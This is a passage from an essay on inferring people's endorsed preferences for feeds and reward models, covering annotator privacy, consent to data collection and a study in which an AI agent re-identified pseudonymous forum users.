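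The researchers built a test on this principle. A model reads 5, 20 or 40 choices by an invented user, who always picks the option that combines a certain value with a certain surface feature. For example, the user might always pick avoiding harm in formal language over justice in informal language. The model must then predict whether the user would choose avoiding harm in informal language or justice in formal language.

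Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta followed the underlying value in 30% of more than 100,000 trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. More examples didn't help, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Telling the models to follow the underlying value raised the rate to 33%, and asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

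The doubter's reading history is ambiguous in the same way. Suppose everything she reads is a long, personal story that questions her religion's teachings. A feed could learn either that she wants to examine those teachings or that she likes long stories about faith. If it learned the second, it might recommend memoirs by happy converts and leave out a short essay on the question that troubles her.

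The choices given to the models fit the value and the surface feature equally well, so the test doesn't show that the models made mistakes. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that following the value isn't always the reasonable prediction. They also tested predictions from examples in a prompt, not reward models trained on large amounts of data. People can also endorse a surface preference; someone may simply like formal language. Still, the results are a reason to ask the doubter what she is looking for instead of collecting more of her clicks.

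### Predicting private behavior without making it the goal

Engineers can train one model to predict what a person will do and another to score what that person endorses. The first might predict that the viewer will finish a humiliation clip, while the second would score the clip low because he has asked for fewer of them. The prediction is still useful because the feed can use it to identify when he is likely to get stuck and might welcome a break. Milli and colleagues cite an earlier method that counts passive engagement only to the extent that it agrees with what users say they want.

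Companies can turn a prediction into a goal without putting it in the reward, by using it to decide what to release. Han and colleagues found that their reward model's scores closely tracked how many hearts ten versions of the chatbot received, with a correlation of 0.95, so they suggest using the model, along with other checks, to block any new version that would get fewer. Suppose a company trains 20 versions of a feed to serve endorsed preferences, but releases only the one that people watch longest. It has selected for watch time, even though no reward model scored watch time. Keeping prediction separate from the goal therefore requires keeping them separate in release decisions too.

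### Asking users later what they endorse

People can give better feedback once they know how things turned out. *RLHS* (2025) compared a shopping-advice chatbot trained on immediate feedback with one trained on feedback that took simulated later outcomes into account. People were slightly more satisfied with the first chatbot at the time, but their satisfaction fell significantly when they learned the outcome, and they were then more satisfied with the second.

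A shopper can discover that a product lacks a feature the chatbot promised, but the viewer won't discover any such fact about his evening, so his later answer depends on his own judgment of it. Asking later also won't help people who still hold a false belief that a chatbot encouraged, because they don't know that anything went wrong.

Another objection is that too few people will answer. Lazar and colleagues note that usually only a small minority of users touch the controls feeds already offer. If the feed learns mainly from those who respond, it may serve the most reflective users well while still serving everyone else according to their clicks. Engineers could ask a random sample of people a few questions each, then train a model to predict everyone else's answers. But the feed should treat these predictions as guesses about what people would endorse.

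### Protecting labelers while keeping them accountable

People who judge sensitive material may want protection too. An annotator from the doubter's community might hesitate to rate a criticism of its teachings favorably if her name were attached to the rating. A company could give each annotator a code, let a separate office keep the list of names, and check accuracy with questions that have known answers. This would let the company hold annotators responsible for careless work but not for their opinions.

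However, the code may not hide annotators for long, because a long series of explanations under one code could reveal a lot about the person who wrote them. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) shows that models can learn individual annotators' habits from how they explain their labels. These habits may reflect politics, culture or other sensitive traits, so the paper recommends using models of particular annotators only with appropriate consent.

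Companies would protect annotators better by not linking each person's answers together. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) describes a way to predict annotators' ratings from survey answers, such as their preferences about online content, without linking ratings to individual IDs. Companies could also use randomized response to make each rating deniable. But the less a company can connect a person's ratings, the harder it is to notice random clicking or to ask that person again later. These protections therefore make most sense for the few subjects on which an honest rating could hurt the annotator.

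### Discarding what people disown

The simplest proposal is to delete the data people disown. If the viewer says he regrets watching clips late at night, the company could remove those views from its training data. The reward model would then not be trained on them as evidence of what he wants.

But deletion removes his objection along with the record of what he watched, so the feed might offer him the same clips again next week. It would be better to delete the details of what he watched and keep a note that he doesn't want clips of this kind. The 4chan experiment suggests a similar problem in pretraining, where removing every example of an unwanted behavior can make that behavior harder to control.

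Someone also has to decide when a person has disowned an interest. The doubter, fearing that an elder will see her answer, could tell her feed that she is ashamed of her reading. If a company took that answer as a reason to erase the interest from its model, it would be imposing the elder's wishes on her. But if she asks the company to delete her history, it should do so without questioning her reasons, because she bears the risk. Deletion protects her whether or not it improves the reward model.

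### Consent and covert collection

Data on private behavior are valuable partly because people aren't thinking about who might use the data. The experiments on people who train AI showed that they may change what they do when they think about the training. This gives companies a reason to collect the data without drawing attention to it.

Covert collection takes advantage of a false belief. The doubter reads because she thinks nobody is keeping a record, and she might stop if she knew otherwise. The company gets an accurate record of her interests only by exposing her to a risk she would have refused. Good intentions don't change this, since a leak would harm her just as much whatever the record was for.

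Disclosing AI training in the terms of service does little to solve the problem. Treiman and colleagues found that people who agree to AI training without reading about it behave much as if nobody had told them. So a company can get formal consent and still observe natural behavior, but only because its users haven't thought about what they agreed to.

Companies could instead ask for permission afterward. On Sunday morning, a company could show the viewer a summary of his week on the feed and ask whether it may learn from it. He would have behaved naturally and could make an informed decision. But the company must record the week before it can ask, so this works only if users have already agreed to temporary records and the records stay on their devices until they give permission.

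The people who refuse to share their histories will also differ from those who agree. Suppose ten of 100 users secretly read about leaving their religion, and eight of those ten are the only users who refuse. The remaining data would show two such readers among 92 people, or about 2% instead of 10%. A reward model trained on these data would underestimate how many people value accounts of leaving a religion. That is a loss, but it doesn't entitle the company to the histories of the eight who refused.

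Lazar and colleagues propose feeds in which users tell a language model what they want. These would avoid most of this data collection, because the model could read the content itself and wouldn't need a log of everyone's clicks. They add that techniques for hiding individual records leave other harms of mass surveillance in place, such as the power it gives a few companies. But a feed that relies on descriptions would miss whatever people aren't willing to put into words, and the doubter might be unable to type her question even on her own phone.

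### When pseudonyms stop working

Companies often promise to remove names before using people's data. *CharacterFlywheel*, for example, describes filtering out identifying details before annotators see the conversations or models train on them. This protects people only if nobody can work out who they are from what remains.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can identify people from anonymized text. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their profiles to their real identities on LinkedIn. The researchers summarized what each person had posted, removed names and other direct identifiers, and gave the summary to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent identified 226 of the users (67%), named the wrong person for 25, and declined to guess for the rest. Each attempt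 cost $1 to $4.

People who link to their own LinkedIn page aren't trying hard to hide, so most pseudonymous users would be harder to find. The researchers therefore also tested the agent on interviews in which scientists had told an AI system how they used AI in their work. Anthropic had published the interviews with some details removed to protect the participants. Of 33 scientists who discussed their past research, the agent appears to have identified nine correctly and two wrongly. These figures are less certain because the researchers had to judge the matches themselves.

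The agent needed no special access. It used the kinds of clues a human investigator would, such as a person's job, interests and past projects, but worked in minutes instead of hours. Lermen and colleagues conclude that pseudonymous users can no longer assume that identifying them takes too much effort to be worthwhile. People who agreed to share "anonymous" data a few years ago therefore now face a larger risk than the one they accepted.

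The finding could also make the data less useful. If the doubter learns that software could connect a forum account to her, she may stop posting, or post only what she could defend to her family. Her posts would then resemble her public statements, and a model trained on them would learn less about what she thinks. Lermen and colleagues didn't study whether people have begun to change their behavior. The change may be slow, since almost half of the X users in Chuai and colleagues' survey hadn't known that their likes were now private.

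People who follow such news will probably become cautious first. A growing share of the remaining candid posts will then come from people who don't know they can be traced and who are least able to give informed consent to the use of their posts.
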